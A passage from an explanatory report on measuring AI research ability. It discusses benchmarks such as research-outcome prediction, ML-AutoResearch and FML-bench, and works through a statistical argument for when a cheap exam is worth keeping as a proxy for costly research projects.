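| Research tasks with a numerical score | Computing time for every attempt | Moderate, since practice raises scores but may also teach research skills | Engineering and experiments, in a limited number of fields |
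| Unpublished research questions | Up to $3,000 each in the shadow evaluations, plus experiments and graders | High, but only until the answer is public | Most of a project, but very few questions |

Asking a model to predict the results of recorded experiments takes far less compute than running them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on records of 2,653 experiments that took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, or about 65 hours each. The models' scores depended heavily on whether they received notes from earlier experiments. Without the notes, 13 models' predictions had rank correlations with the real results of between −0.36 and 0.62. With the notes, the range was 0.64 to 0.90, so the worst model with notes did better than the best model without them. A laboratory comparing models from two companies on this test would need to give both the same notes.

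Developers can train for work samples too. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), training on automatically generated research tasks also raised scores on a separate benchmark, MLAgentBench, by 0.101 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.294 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Little of the training material came from tasks in the evaluation, so the models had probably learned something more general. This is stronger evidence of general ability than a gain on the training tasks alone, but both sets of tasks are machine learning problems with a score to improve.

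The main weakness of work samples is their narrow coverage. *FML-bench* (2026) has 18 tasks in ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and causality, which is broad for this kind of benchmark but narrow compared with an exam benchmark such as MMLU. Its tasks also start from public research code, so a model may already have been trained on some of the published improvements.

### When a cheap proxy is worth keeping

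A direct test of research can be less informative than an indirect one if it includes only a few projects. Suppose models' true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each model attempts $n$ independent projects, the correlation between its observed and true success rates is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.24/n}}$$

where 0.01 is the variance of the true rates and 0.24 is the average variance of a single success or failure. With four projects, the correlation is only 0.38. An exam that correlated with the true rate at 0.6 would be as informative as about 14 projects, which could cost $42,000 per model at $3,000 each. A laboratory choosing among 50 models could therefore save a great deal by using the exam to make a shortlist.

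The argument depends on the figure of 0.6, which nobody has established for research. If test-specific training reduced it to 0.3, the exam would be only as informative as two or three projects. Adding questions wouldn't help, because it would make the scores more precise without making them a better measure of research ability. Giving every model the same preparation might restore some of the exam's value. When Wang and Heckel did this, the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, became more alike.

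A laboratory that uses an exam to choose five models out of 50 should also give research projects to a few models that did badly on the exam. If it tests only the high scorers, it will never find out that the exam rejected a good researcher, and the narrow range of scores will make it hard to tell whether the exam still predicts research ability.
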